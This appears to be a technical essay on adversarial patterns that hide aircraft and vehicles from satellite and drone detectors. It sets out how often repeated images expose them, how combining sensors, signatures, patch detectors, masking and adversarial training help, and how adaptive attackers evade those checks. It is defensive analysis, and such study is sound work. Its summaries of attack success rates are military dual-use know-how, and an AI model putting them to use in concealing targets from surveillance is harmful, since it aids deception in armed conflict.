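An aircraft that stays on an apron for two weeks may appear in a dozen satellite images, and a drone overhead can record thousands of frames of it in a few minutes. A pattern that hides the aircraft in most images may still fail in some. Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculate that even if a pattern hid a moving vehicle 99% of the time, a detector processing video would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They think that is often enough for well-designed software to track the vehicle.

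### The arithmetic of repeated looks

A pattern with a 99% success rate fails in one frame out of 100, on average. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds. If s is the share of images in which the pattern works and n is the number of images, then:

chance of at least one detection = 1 − sⁿ

With s at 0.99, the chance of at least one detection is 95% over 300 frames, which is ten seconds of video. Over ten satellite passes with one image each, it is just under 10%. With one pass a day, it would take about ten months to reach 95%.

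The calculation is very sensitive to the success rate:

| Share of images in which the pattern works | Chance of detection in 10 images | Chance of detection in 300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 95% |
| 95% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The two lower success rates are close to those Guo and colleagues measured on edited images. With their coloured squares added, Faster R-CNN missed 95% of the aircraft and YOLOv5u missed 80%. By this formula, ten passes would probably expose an aircraft to YOLOv5u but not to Faster R-CNN.

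### Why the misses repeat

The formula holds only if missing the aircraft in one image doesn't affect the detector's chance of spotting it in the next. RAND makes the same assumption in its calculation and acknowledges this in a note in the report. But the pattern on the aircraft stays the same, and two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a detector that misses the aircraft in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

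*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for self-driving cars, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by the way a car's surface reflects light, because that cause is present in every frame. A pattern on a fuselage is also a property of the surface, so the errors it causes may not be independent either.

A 99% success rate could mean that every aircraft has a 1% chance of detection in each image. If those chances are independent, the chance of detecting a particular aircraft at least once in 300 images is 95%. The rate could also mean that the detector always finds one aircraft in 100 and never finds the other 99, in which case the chance stays at 1% after 300 images. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, so the 95% figure overstates the defender's chance of detection.

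Satellite images taken on different days vary more than consecutive video frames, because the sunlight, haze and viewing angle change. The operator may therefore learn more from ten such images than from ten consecutive frames.

Software that wrongly treats misses as independent can also misinterpret a run of them. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a car that stayed in place but that a detector, after following it for some time, missed for three time steps. If the detector misses 5% of the time and each miss is independent, three in a row are so unlikely that the calculated probability of the car still being there falls from 99.9% to 11%. When Motro and Ghosh allowed for misses that persist, it fell only to 87.5%. On an airfield, the same mistake would lead the software to report that a hidden aircraft had left.

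### One detection is not yet a track

Tracking software links detections from successive frames into a track. To filter out false alarms, it usually ignores an object until the detector has found it several times. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings for self-driving cars. At 30 frames a second, the software starts a track after six consecutive detections and drops it after 60 frames without a detection.

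Under RAND's assumptions, a vehicle that the detector finds in 1% of frames would almost never start such a track. The chance of six detections in a row is one in a trillion, so the software would have to run for about a thousand years to get them. RAND's "clever processing algorithm" would have to accept scattered detections instead, which would also let in more false alarms.

A parked aircraft is easier to expose with repeated images, because all its detections fall on the same spot. But Motro and Ghosh point out that false alarms often come from fixed features of a place seen from a certain angle, so a painted marking could also produce repeated detections on one spot.

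A system that uses still satellite images does not need to track the aircraft from frame to frame. If its alert rule forwards every detection, a single one sends the image to an analyst, who can see both the aircraft and the pattern on it. The detector gets few chances to find the aircraft in satellite images, but each detection matters more than a single detection in video.

Research on self-driving cars supports RAND's view that an attack has to beat the whole system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks that hide stop signs from detectors, and none of them caused the complete driving system to break a traffic rule. The researchers then designed an attack using knowledge of the car's motion and the rest of the system beyond the detector, and the rate of violations rose by around 70%. An aircraft's owner would similarly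 need to know how often satellites pass and what the alert rule forwards, but only the satellites' orbits are easy to find out.

### Satellite images of the same place

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, tested one pattern against several satellite images of the same place. They used 66 series of at least eight images taken at different times. A classifier gave each whole image one of 63 labels, such as "hospital" or "park". The researchers had the classifier's weights and digitally inserted a computed square in the middle of each image to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label.

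| Images used to compute the square | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12–19% | 38–51% |
| Four | 31–53% | 52–67% |

The ranges cover three sizes of square, and larger squares worked better. The rate for the chosen label more than doubled with four images instead of one.

However, these rates appear to cover every image in a series, including the ones used to compute the square. In a series of eight, a square that worked only on those images would score 12.5% in the first row and 50% in the second. The improvement may therefore be a poor guide to how well the square would work on future images. The squares also caused many other errors, but there was no random square as a control, so it is unclear how many came simply from covering the middle of the scene.

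In one example, the square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building, but the classifier correctly labeled the next image of the same helipad. The two images look very similar to a person. The images in a series did not line up exactly, so the square landed in a slightly different place each time, which would not happen with a real square on the ground. But Czaja and colleagues used only images with a high sun, little cloud and a modest viewing angle, so real passes would vary more.

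The helipad shows that misses do not always repeat from one pass to the next. But the study tested labels for whole scenes, so it does not show how often a detector would find a disguised aircraft on a later pass.

### Why a printed pattern may fail in infrared or radar

A camera records the colours of reflected sunlight. A thermal infrared sensor records the heat a surface gives off, and differently coloured squares in a printed pattern can have nearly the same temperature. Radar records the echo of its own pulses, which depends on shape and material. A pattern printed in ink may therefore be invisible to thermal sensors and radar, while the aircraft's warm engines and metal wings remain visible.

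Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained separate classifiers on the visible and infrared versions of the same overhead pictures of vehicles. The infrared classifier resisted the two simplest of six attacks when the researchers computed them on other channels, but the other four still worked against most channels. However, the researchers edited the attacks directly into the infrared images, which someone painting a vehicle cannot do, so the results apply to an attacker who can alter the image feed.

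Radar also has weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of radar reflectors, which show up as bright spots. They placed public radar images of ten types of military vehicle in larger radar scenes and trained a detector to find and identify the vehicles.

| Reflectors in the scene | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| On the vehicles | 32% |
| At random places | 57% |
| On the vehicles, after retraining the detector | 56% |

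A correct answer required both a box in the right place and the right type of vehicle, so the drop from 57% to 32% may include vehicles that the detector found but misidentified. The drop therefore does not show how many vehicles went undetected. The recovery after retraining shows that the vehicles were still recognisable, but the defender has to know about the reflectors before retraining the detector to handle them.

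The RAND team consider reflectors a poor tactic because bright spots draw attention and might prompt the defender to send a camera. They conclude that, apart from digital attacks, using AI to read radar images adds no weakness that an enemy would exploit in practice. That conclusion is broad for a study that simulated one technique on ground vehicles. More recently, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reported that patterns optimised for radar images could lower a detector's scores, produce false alarms or make targets vanish from its output.

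### Combining the sensors

Zhang and colleagues expect a printed pattern to fail against a system that also uses radar and intercepted communications. They assume that at least one of the three sensors detects the object, which makes failure more likely and leaves the problem of how to combine the results.

They warn against a simple majority vote among sensors. Suppose a pattern hides a parked aircraft from the camera's model, radar detects the aircraft, and a radio sensor picks up nothing because nobody nearby is transmitting. The aircraft would be missed by two votes to one. A rule that accepts a report from any one sensor would keep the radar detection, but it would also pass on every sensor's false alarms.

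Their main example is a fatal accident in 2018, when an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the street at night. The software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when the label changes. American accident investigators said the updated system would have prevented the collision.

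The RAND team recommends keeping a running record of every object and matching new detections to it, even if sensors label the same object differently. On an airfield, the record might show that radar found something the size of an aircraft on Monday and a camera identified a transport plane in the same spot on Tuesday. If the detector finds nothing there on Wednesday, the system can request another look instead of deleting the entry.

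Other systems feed all the sensor data into a single network, which learns how to combine them. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that standard models of this kind were "surprisingly vulnerable" when an attacker altered only one input, even though the unaltered inputs outnumbered it. This is probably because a network trained on clean data doesn't need to learn when to discount a sensor's data.

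Satellite photographs and radar images are also difficult to combine in practice. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025) notes that most detectors that use both assume the images are complete and precisely aligned, but matching pairs are hard to get.

### Attacks on more than one sensor

Some attacks now work on more than one type of sensor, although Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attacks were limited to one. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of over 80% with a single patch against visible and infrared detectors, and also tested the patch physically. In physical tests reported in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023), a patch hid pedestrians from an infrared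 detector at every angle tested, but it was fully reliable against the visible-light detector only within 15 degrees of straight on.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the airfield case because some of its images show vehicles filmed from drones. On those images, the researchers mainly targeted a detector that combines visible and infrared images. A basic pattern hid 32% of the vehicles, and adding a matching change in the infrared image raised this to 53%. The full method hid 64% and cut the detector's mean average precision from 88% to 22%.

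Part of the full method's success came from shifting the vehicle's infrared image slightly away from its visible one, so that the detector could no longer match them. Zhu and colleagues intend this to represent the mismatch that occurs when two sensors record a moving scene at slightly different times. A parked aircraft does not move between exposures, and paint cannot shift its infrared image away from its visible one. The 64% figure is therefore more relevant to someone who can edit the image feed than to someone on the apron. The experiments were also simulations on existing images.

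These studies weaken the claim that a second sensor defeats the attack, but much of RAND's argument is unaffected because they combine visible light with infrared. None tests one physical pattern against both a camera and a radar satellite.

### What an analyst would notice

A person can easily spot a garish square, so Zhu and colleagues made their patterns imitate rust, dried mud or ordinary camouflage. These resembled the original surface more closely than earlier patterns did, as measured by image-similarity formulas, but the researchers did not test whether people could spot them. Even a pattern that looks like rust leaves the outline of the aircraft visible.

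But analysts who work from alerts rarely open an image without a box. There are several ways to show them such images.

**Random checks** are the simplest way for analysts to catch the hidden aircraft. If they open a random 5% of the images in which the model detected nothing, the repeated-look formula gives a 40% chance that they open at least one of ten images showing the aircraft. The formula's assumption of independence holds here because the pattern cannot influence a random selection. For a customer with 300 such images a day, 5% means opening 15. The analyst still has to search each one without a box to guide them, and may overlook a small aircraft in a large scene.

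Analysts can also use random checks to estimate how often the detector misses aircraft overall. If they check 300 randomly chosen images in which it marked no aircraft, and find none that it missed, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 such images contains a missed aircraft. Such checks would expose a widely used pattern, but could easily miss one disguised aircraft among thousands of images.

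**Alerts when sensors disagree** make better use of the analyst's time because they point to a particular place, but they also occur when nothing is hidden. Suppose an airfield has 100 aircraft, and the camera's model and the radar's model each miss 10% of them independently. The models will disagree about 18 aircraft on average when none is hidden, and a hidden aircraft will add only one more. If the satellites pass hours apart, aircraft that take off or land in between will cause further alerts. If both models miss the hidden aircraft, there will be no alert for it.

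A buyer with only photographs can run the detector on the same image at several sizes. Zhang and colleagues expect a pattern to fail at some sizes, and they suggest having a person check the image when the results conflict. But patterns computed with random resizing, like those in the aircraft studies, may work over a wider range of sizes.

**Comparison with earlier images** is useful at an airfield that analysts already watch. A lower count from the detector is weak evidence by itself, because aircraft come and go, so an analyst should check the place where the missing aircraft stood. The new image will show bare concrete if the aircraft has left, or a strange new object if someone has covered it with a pattern. An aircraft that arrives already disguised also stands out, because the previous image shows an empty apron.

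Software can do the first comparison of repeated images, but it has to ignore harmless changes. Czaja and colleagues show a crop field that looks completely different from one image to another, and warn that weather, seasons and human activity alter a scene between passes. On an apron, snow, puddles, moving shadows and fuel trucks can cause similar changes. Yu and colleagues tested models that mark changes between images and found them vulnerable to attacks that edit the image file.

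Comparing new images with earlier ones is least useful when analysts search a long coastline for aircraft in unexpected places. They may have no recent image of the right spot, and there will be too many changes to examine by eye. Random checks can still find the aircraft, but an analyst is unlikely to open the right image. Radar can search the coastline independently of the camera, but this helps only if a radar detection alone is enough to send the image to an analyst.

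## What input validation can and cannot check

Random checks take up an analyst's time with images that are nearly all harmless. Input validation software instead examines every image and flags suspicious ones before anyone relies on the detector's answer.

Input validation has to check both whether the image is what the sensor recorded and whether the scene contained something placed there to mislead the model. An unaltered photograph of an aircraft with a deceptive pattern on its back passes the first check and should fail the second.

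### Signatures and provenance records

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one pixel of an image changes the hash, and nobody has found a practical way to edit a file and keep the same hash. A customer who knows the right hash can compute the hash of the image that arrives and compare the two. But an intruder who can replace the image can often replace a hash stored beside it.

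A digital signature closes that gap. The supplier keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives its customers a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. The process has five steps:

1. The ground station computes a hash over the image together with the time, the satellite's name and the map coordinates.
2. It signs the hash with the private key.
3. It sends the image, the details and the signature to the customer.
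4. The customer's server computes the hash again from what arrived, and uses the public key to test whether the signature belongs to that hash.
5. If the signature doesn't match, the server sets the image aside and raises an alarm.

If the signature doesn't cover the time and place of capture, an intruder could replace today's image with a genuine, correctly signed one from last week, when the apron was empty.

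Suppliers also change images for good reasons. They correct the geometry, add map coordinates and compress the file, and each of these steps changes the hash. A provenance record allows for this. Every program that handles the image adds a signed entry with the hash of the file it received, the work it did and the hash of the file it passed on. Here is an invented record, with the hashes cut to four characters:

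| Step | Hash received | Work done | Hash passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station | – | Stored the satellite's data | 3f9a |
| Supplier, first program | 3f9a | Formed the picture and added coordinates | 81c2 |
| Supplier, second program | 81c2 | Compressed the picture | d047 |

Suppose an intruder gets into the supplier's storage between the two programs and paints out an aircraft. The second program then receives a file with a different hash, say 5be1, so its entry no longer follows from the previous one. The customer's server can detect this break without knowing what the intruder changed.

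The signed record doesn't reveal edits made before the first signature or inside a program that then signs the result. A customer who also buys the original data can repeat the supplier's processing and compare the results. A stolen private key is worse because the thief can sign anything. Signing the data on board the satellite would also protect it during the downlink.

Signatures also stop the resizing trick with the car park, as long as the attacker edits the file after the supplier signs it. They don't protect against a pattern on the fuselage or a transmitter that adds false echoes to a radar image, because the sensor records these before anyone signs the data, so every hash still matches.

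### Looking for edits in unsigned images

A firm that buys its images through resellers may have no signature to check, but it can look for traces of editing in the pixels. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) cites work that locates pasted areas by attributing image content to the sensor that recorded it.

*Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) compares how well 20 model designs distinguish authentic satellite images from images with AI-generated content, small changes to individual pixels, or adversarial patches. When the test images resembled the training images, the models generally recognised the generated content and the patches. Their most common failure was confusing authentic images with subtly altered ones. They also had trouble with types of manipulation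 missing from their training and with images from outside collections. Zaveri and Maiya warn that a strong benchmark score does not guarantee reliable screening in use.

These models are weakest at detecting subtle pixel changes, but such changes require access to the image file, and a signature exposes them however small they are. The patches that signatures let through are easier for these models to recognise, at least if the models have trained on similar ones.

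An attack can leave input validation very little to find. In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023), Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues attacked a model that identified with 92% accuracy whether a 200-metre square of Rio de Janeiro contained a building. They used the model's weights to run DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. It always succeeded, taking 226 seconds on average, and the altered images were very difficult to tell from the originals by eye.

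Researchers also lack good fakes to test on. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports that many images in existing collections are recognizable as fakes because of blur, warped shapes or even web logos. A model trained on them may learn to spot these flaws instead of the manipulation. The team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, made 30 fakes more carefully, by pasting in pieces of other satellite images or having a generative model fill in an area. The pasted pieces include runway and bare ground, which someone would use to cover an aircraft. The team offers the set for testing but has not yet published any detection method's results on it. Because the set has only 30 fakes, each one a method misses will lower its detection rate by more than three percentage points.

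### Looking for the pattern

The garish squares in the aircraft studies are easy for a person to see, so a second detector might find them too. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tried this with ten published patterns, some by Thys and colleagues and some from the TNO study. He pasted them into 1,667 pieces of satellite image and trained a detector to find the patterns themselves. He measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

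F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The detector scored 0.999 on 1,029 other images, which is about two mistakes (missed patterns and false alarms combined) for every 1,000 patterns found. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, his shorter account of the test, Van Etten concludes that it hardly matters whether a pattern confuses the first detector if a second one finds the pattern so easily.

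The test was easy because the same ten patterns appeared in training and in the test, with only their size and position varied. For a harder test, Van Etten computed 24 new patterns against a detector of cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, and made many of them partly transparent to make them less noticeable. He trained a pattern detector on ten of these and tested it on all 24. The averages for the groups below come from his individual results.

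| Pattern on the vehicles | F1 for finding vehicles | F1 for finding the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | – |
| The ten used in training, average | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Twelve others, average | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| First black-and-white pattern | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Second black-and-white pattern | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The average score for finding the 24 patterns was 0.68, which was 24% higher than the score for finding unpatterned vehicles. Most of the patterns were easier to find than the vehicles they were meant to hide. Twelve of the 14 unfamiliar patterns were nearly as easy to find as the familiar ones.

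The other two patterns almost escaped detection, and one of them lowered the vehicle score more than any other pattern in the study. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the coloured patterns in the training set. Retraining would probably fix this particular weakness once someone noticed it, but he does not settle how varied the defender's training set would need to be.

On an airfield, finding the pattern is enough, because the analyst then knows where to look and can plainly see the aircraft. But Van Etten tested only computed patterns he had pasted into images. A detector trained on them will probably miss tyres on a wing or zebra stripes, and it cannot reveal an aircraft under a hangar roof.

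### Covering the pattern up

Some defences remove the suspicious area of the image before the main detector runs. An influential early version, *Segment and Complete* (Jiang Liu and colleagues, 2022), marked the pixels that seemed to belong to a patch, extended the marked area to a full patch shape and blanked it out.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared it with newer methods, using 13 kinds of attack and 11 detectors. All the images were everyday photographs of people. PAD looks for areas that do not match their surroundings and outlines them with a large general-purpose segmentation model. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that differ from ordinary image content. The table gives the average precision for detecting people in the attacked images.

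| Defence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – |
| Segment and Complete (2022) | 61% | 21% |
| PAD (2024) | 76% | 41% |
| NutNet (2024) | 77% | 56% |

NutNet is also among the fastest. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, so 10,000 images would take one machine about three and a half days.

The results change when the attacker uses a pattern that looks like an ordinary picture, such as a dog:

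| Pattern | No defence | Segment and Complete | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys's method | 33.9% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Natural-looking, first method | 73.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| Natural-looking, second method | 71.2% | 71.4% | 81.3% |

*Segment and Complete* hardly helped against the natural-looking patterns, and its masks barely overlapped with them. But these patterns also did far less damage even without the defense, so making a pattern look ordinary seems to weaken it.

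Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patterns differ statistically from the usual patches, so a defence trained on the usual ones does not recognise them. Many researchers had thought these patterns escape because they contain less fine, noisy detail, but Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference. Van Etten explains his two black-and-white patterns in much the same way as Zheng and colleagues.

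More varied training data helps some defences much more than others. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a collection of 94 patterns and tested them on a pattern outside that collection. *Segment and Complete* improved from 4% to 71%, but Adversarial YOLO improved only from 18% to 22%.

Even a perfect mask cannot restore what the pattern covers. In the TNO study, random noise over 4% of the aircraft's box cut average precision to 52%, and a blank square of that size might do similar harm. A mask in the wrong place can also hide the object. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patterns with a phone, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. On an airfield, the same mistake would remove an undisguised aircraft from the image. It is safer to send the marked area to an analyst and leave the image unchanged.

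### Watching the model's internal signals

A pattern that lowers a detector's scores has to change values inside the network, which software can monitor. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) examines the output of the network's first layer, which responds to edges and simple textures. Adversarial patches tend to produce dense clusters of strong responses there.

Older methods flagged every response above one fixed threshold, so an attacker could try to keep a patch's responses just below it. SpaNN uses 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the strongest response in the image. If the strongest response is 10, the 50% threshold keeps every point with a response of 5 or more. At each threshold, the software counts the remaining points and the clumps they form, and measures how spread out the clumps are. A small network then uses the changes in these figures across the thresholds to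 predict whether the image contains a patch.

On everyday photographs, SpaNN correctly classified 86% to 95% of a mix of clean images and successful attacks. It did about as well on attacks that had failed to hide anything, so it could also alert an operator to failed attempts. But the patches covered 20% of each object's box, compared with 1% or 4% in the TNO study, and smaller patches would presumably leave a weaker trace.

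*Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (Bouhlal and Brust, 2026) compares three sources of evidence of an attack on a model that marks ships in satellite images. For each of ten kinds of altered image, Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, trained a separate classifier to tell altered images from clean ones. The classifier used statistics of the image, such as texture and fine detail; the model's output and running time; or the computer's temperature, power use and load.

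The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The table includes the fast gradient sign method, which RAND also used, and a stronger attack that repeats it in several small steps.

| What the classifier uses | Fast gradient sign method | Repeated version | All ten alterations |
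|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's output and running time | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.52–0.89 |
| Computer's temperature, power and load | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48–0.51 |

The hardware readings were useless for detecting the attacks. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that the attacks barely change the computer's workload, and that background programs hide any difference.

Differences between the tests probably explain why image statistics achieved a perfect score here, while Zaveri and Maiya's models had most trouble with subtle pixel changes. Each of Bouhlal and Brust's classifiers was tested on the same alteration, at the same strength, that it had trained on. Several of the ten alterations were also crude, such as blur or inverted colours. Zaveri and Maiya examined several families of manipulation together and included unfamiliar variants, which is closer to what a real server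 would face.

All ten alterations also covered the whole image. A pattern of 10 by 10 pixels covers 100 of the million pixels in a 1,000 by 1,000 tile. If it changes each of them by 100 brightness levels, the tile's average brightness changes by one hundredth of a level. Whole-image statistics would hardly change, so a check for small patterns has to examine one small area at a time.

### Blurring, shrinking and scrambling

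The operator can also have the server alter every image before detection, which may disrupt an attack even if nobody has noticed it. This works best against fine edits to the file. Suppose four neighbouring pixels each have a brightness of 120, and an attacker changes them to 126, 114, 114 and 126. If the software halves the image's width and height by averaging, the four become one pixel of 120 and the edit disappears. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, and Bouhlal and Brust cite earlier work in which it made two pixel-editing attacks less successful.

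Patches are harder to spoil because their pixels can take any value. Halving an image's width and height can turn a pattern 12 pixels wide, made of black and white blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, into one 6 pixels wide with blocks of 2 by 2 that are still black and white. Zheng and colleagues therefore regard denoising and rescaling as less effective against patches.

Rescaling can still help if the pattern works at only one size. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend keeping several models, each for a different target size in the image, and combining their outputs. If that takes too many resources, they suggest using one model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which would force an enemy to make its patterns unreasonably large. The evidence on size is mixed. One pattern in the Jeep study lost its effect when the team shrank it by a tenth, but the large TNO pattern kept about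 half its effect at half its width.

RAND's pixel scrambling is the drastic version of this approach. It weakened attacks on the small CIFAR-10 classifier but reduced its accuracy by 20%, from 73% to either 53% or 58%, depending on whether the 20% means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. If an aircraft detector's recall fell by 20 points, it would miss 200 more of every 1,000 aircraft even with no attack, which is more than most attackers could hide.

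### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a server receives 250 large satellite images a day and cuts each into 400 tiles, and five of the resulting 100,000 tiles show a disguised aircraft. A check that catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 1% of the clean tiles would, on average, flag four or five disguised aircraft a day along with about 1,000 clean tiles.

It raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and finds four or five of the disguised aircraft. Only one alarm in 223 is real. At a minute each, the alarms take nearly 17 hours of work a day, and analysts who have closed 200 of them in a row without finding anything may stop looking closely. If r is the share of tiles under attack, d the share of attacks the check finds and f its false-alarm rate, then:

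share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

The share is tiny because r is tiny. The rates that Bouhlal and Brust measured for the fast gradient sign method show the same effect when applied to this invented server:

| Check | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Attacked tiles found, out of 5 | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 1,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 223 |
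| Image statistics | 0.5% | 467 | 5.0 | 1 in 95 |
| Model's output and running time | 24% | 24,132 | 2.9 | 1 in 8,356 |

In Bouhlal and Brust's test, where half of the images were attacked, 99.5% of the alarms from image statistics were right. On the invented server, only one image in 20,000 is attacked. Zaveri and Maiya also used a balanced set of images. Balanced sets are sensible for comparing methods, but a buyer can learn very little about daily use from the share of correct alarms in such a test.

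The operator can raise r by running the check only where an attack is likely. If the five disguised aircraft appear in a set of 500 tiles showing known airfields, the hypothetical check raises about five false alarms a day, and nearly half of its alarms are real. This doesn't help with a search along a coastline, where nobody knows which tiles are likely to show disguised aircraft.

Signature checks raise few false alarms because an untouched file with a valid signature always passes. Those that do occur have causes the supplier can correct, such as expired keys and unrecorded format changes.

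### Attackers who plan for the check

So far, nearly all of these results come from patterns whose makers ignored the check. An adaptive attack takes the check into account, and it can defeat a check that did well against other patterns. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN against such attacks by having the optimiser reduce both the model's detection of the person and SpaNN's suspicion score at once. They repeated the test with different weights on the two.

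Designing patterns with more weight on avoiding the SpaNN check reduced their ability to hide people faster than it reduced SpaNN's detection rate. A check that forces this compromise on the attacker is useful even if some patterns get past it. The same patterns also evaded two older checks, Jedi and Themis, more often than published adaptive tests of those checks had suggested, although the patterns weren't designed against either one. Keeping the check secret on the server may therefore protect it only partly, as with the detector itself.

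When Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the masking defences, they bypassed *Segment and Complete* easily, but PAD resisted well. They attributed this to PAD's complicated segmentation model, which makes it hard for the optimiser to calculate how to change the pattern. This protection is weaker than it seems, because an attacker may find another way to do the calculation. For that reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described defences of this kind in 2018 as giving "a false sense of security".

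*ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from a fixed overhead camera, uses attackers who know the defence and the model's weights as its standard test, because they are the hardest to resist. An attacker outside a secure server knows less, but a buyer can't be sure what has leaked. A check that passes the harder test gives some assurance whether or not there has been a leak.

A buyer should also ask for results on patterns that resemble rust, dirt or ordinary markings, since checks trained on garish squares do worst on patterns unlike their training examples. The same test should measure the false-alarm rate on clean images from the buyer's own satellites. A vendor can make almost any check catch more attacks by lowering its threshold, but the check will then flag more clean images, and a test on attacked images alone would not show this.

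## What adversarial training and certified defences add

Input validation checks images for signs of an attack without changing the detector. The operator can also change the detector so that patterns are less likely to fool it. In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked images, and the software computes new attacks as the model changes. A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can hide certain objects.

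### The min-max objective

Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the standard form of adversarial training in 2017:

min over weights θ of: average over images x of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct answer for the image, and the loss L measures how far the model's answer is from it. The inner step (max) keeps the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change to the image that raises the loss the most. The outer step (min) then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Training alternates between the two steps, so each attack targets the current model.

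Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network. The usual approximation repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and trims the change whenever it exceeds the limit. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per batch of images, to update the weights. Ten steps per batch raise that to eleven pairs, so a two-day training run takes about 22 days. Using fewer steps is faster but produces weaker attacks, and the model may learn to resist only those.

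### What changes for a detector and a patch

A detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and label it, and its loss adds up the errors in all three tasks. The inner step of adversarial training can raise the loss by causing any of these errors. If false boxes raise it fastest, as in the attack from RAND's Jeep test, the training may include few examples of hidden aircraft.

Madry's group allowed a slight change to every pixel, whereas a patch can change pixels by any amount but only within a small area. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, confine the change to that area by multiplying it by a mask, a grid with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. The inner step must then choose the patch's position as well as its colours. Earlier methods for classifiers tried several positions and kept the most harmful. Trying ten positions on each of 20 aircraft, one at a time,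 would take 200 extra runs of the detector.

Li and colleagues avoid most of this work. They place a patch at random within each object's box, divide the patch into 64 squares, and use one gradient calculation to pick the 32 that affect the loss most. The random position also stops the detector from learning to find the patch and draw a box around it.

They save more time by using the same backward pass to update both the attack and the weights, and they report using an amount of computation comparable to ordinary training. But they started with an adversarially trained backbone, so a buyer starting from scratch would need more computation.

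### Retraining on patterns already seen

An approach that needs less computation leaves out the inner step. The defender collects known patterns, pastes them into training images with the correct boxes, and trains as usual. This can repair a known weakness, as when the performance of RAND's radar model recovered after training on reflectors. But it doesn't test what happens when the attacker computes a new pattern against the retrained model.

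Suppose a model detects an aircraft when its score is above 0.50. Pattern P lowers the score to 0.20, and pattern Q lowers it to 0.25. Retraining on P might raise the first score to 0.80 but the second only to 0.30, so Q would still hide the aircraft. Adversarial training would next compute Q, or something close to it, because that is now the most harmful change available.

Adversarial YOLO, a defence from 2021, adds patches to the training images and teaches the detector to recognise them. Li and colleagues applied it to Faster R-CNN, then used Thys's method to compute a new pattern against the defended detector. Under attack, the defended detector's average precision (AP) for detecting people was 39.0%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. The defence also reduced AP on clean photographs from 96.2% to 90.0%.

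A test can hide this weakness if it reuses the training patterns, as Van Etten's first test of a pattern detector did. To avoid this, *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests patch-recognition software separately on familiar and unfamiliar patterns.

Training on a more varied collection can help, as Zheng and colleagues found with their 94 patterns.

### Results on people

Li and colleagues report the most detailed recent results for adversarial training of detectors. They trained their models on about 118,000 everyday photographs and tested them mainly on detecting people, against an attacker with full knowledge of each defended model.

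They tried Thys's square and two textures that cover a person's clothes, one a repeating pattern and the other an imitation of ordinary camouflage. They tested the textures on computer-rendered people in photographed scenes, and these scenes have their own clean score. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Clean photographs | Thys's square | Clean rendered scenes | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
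|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
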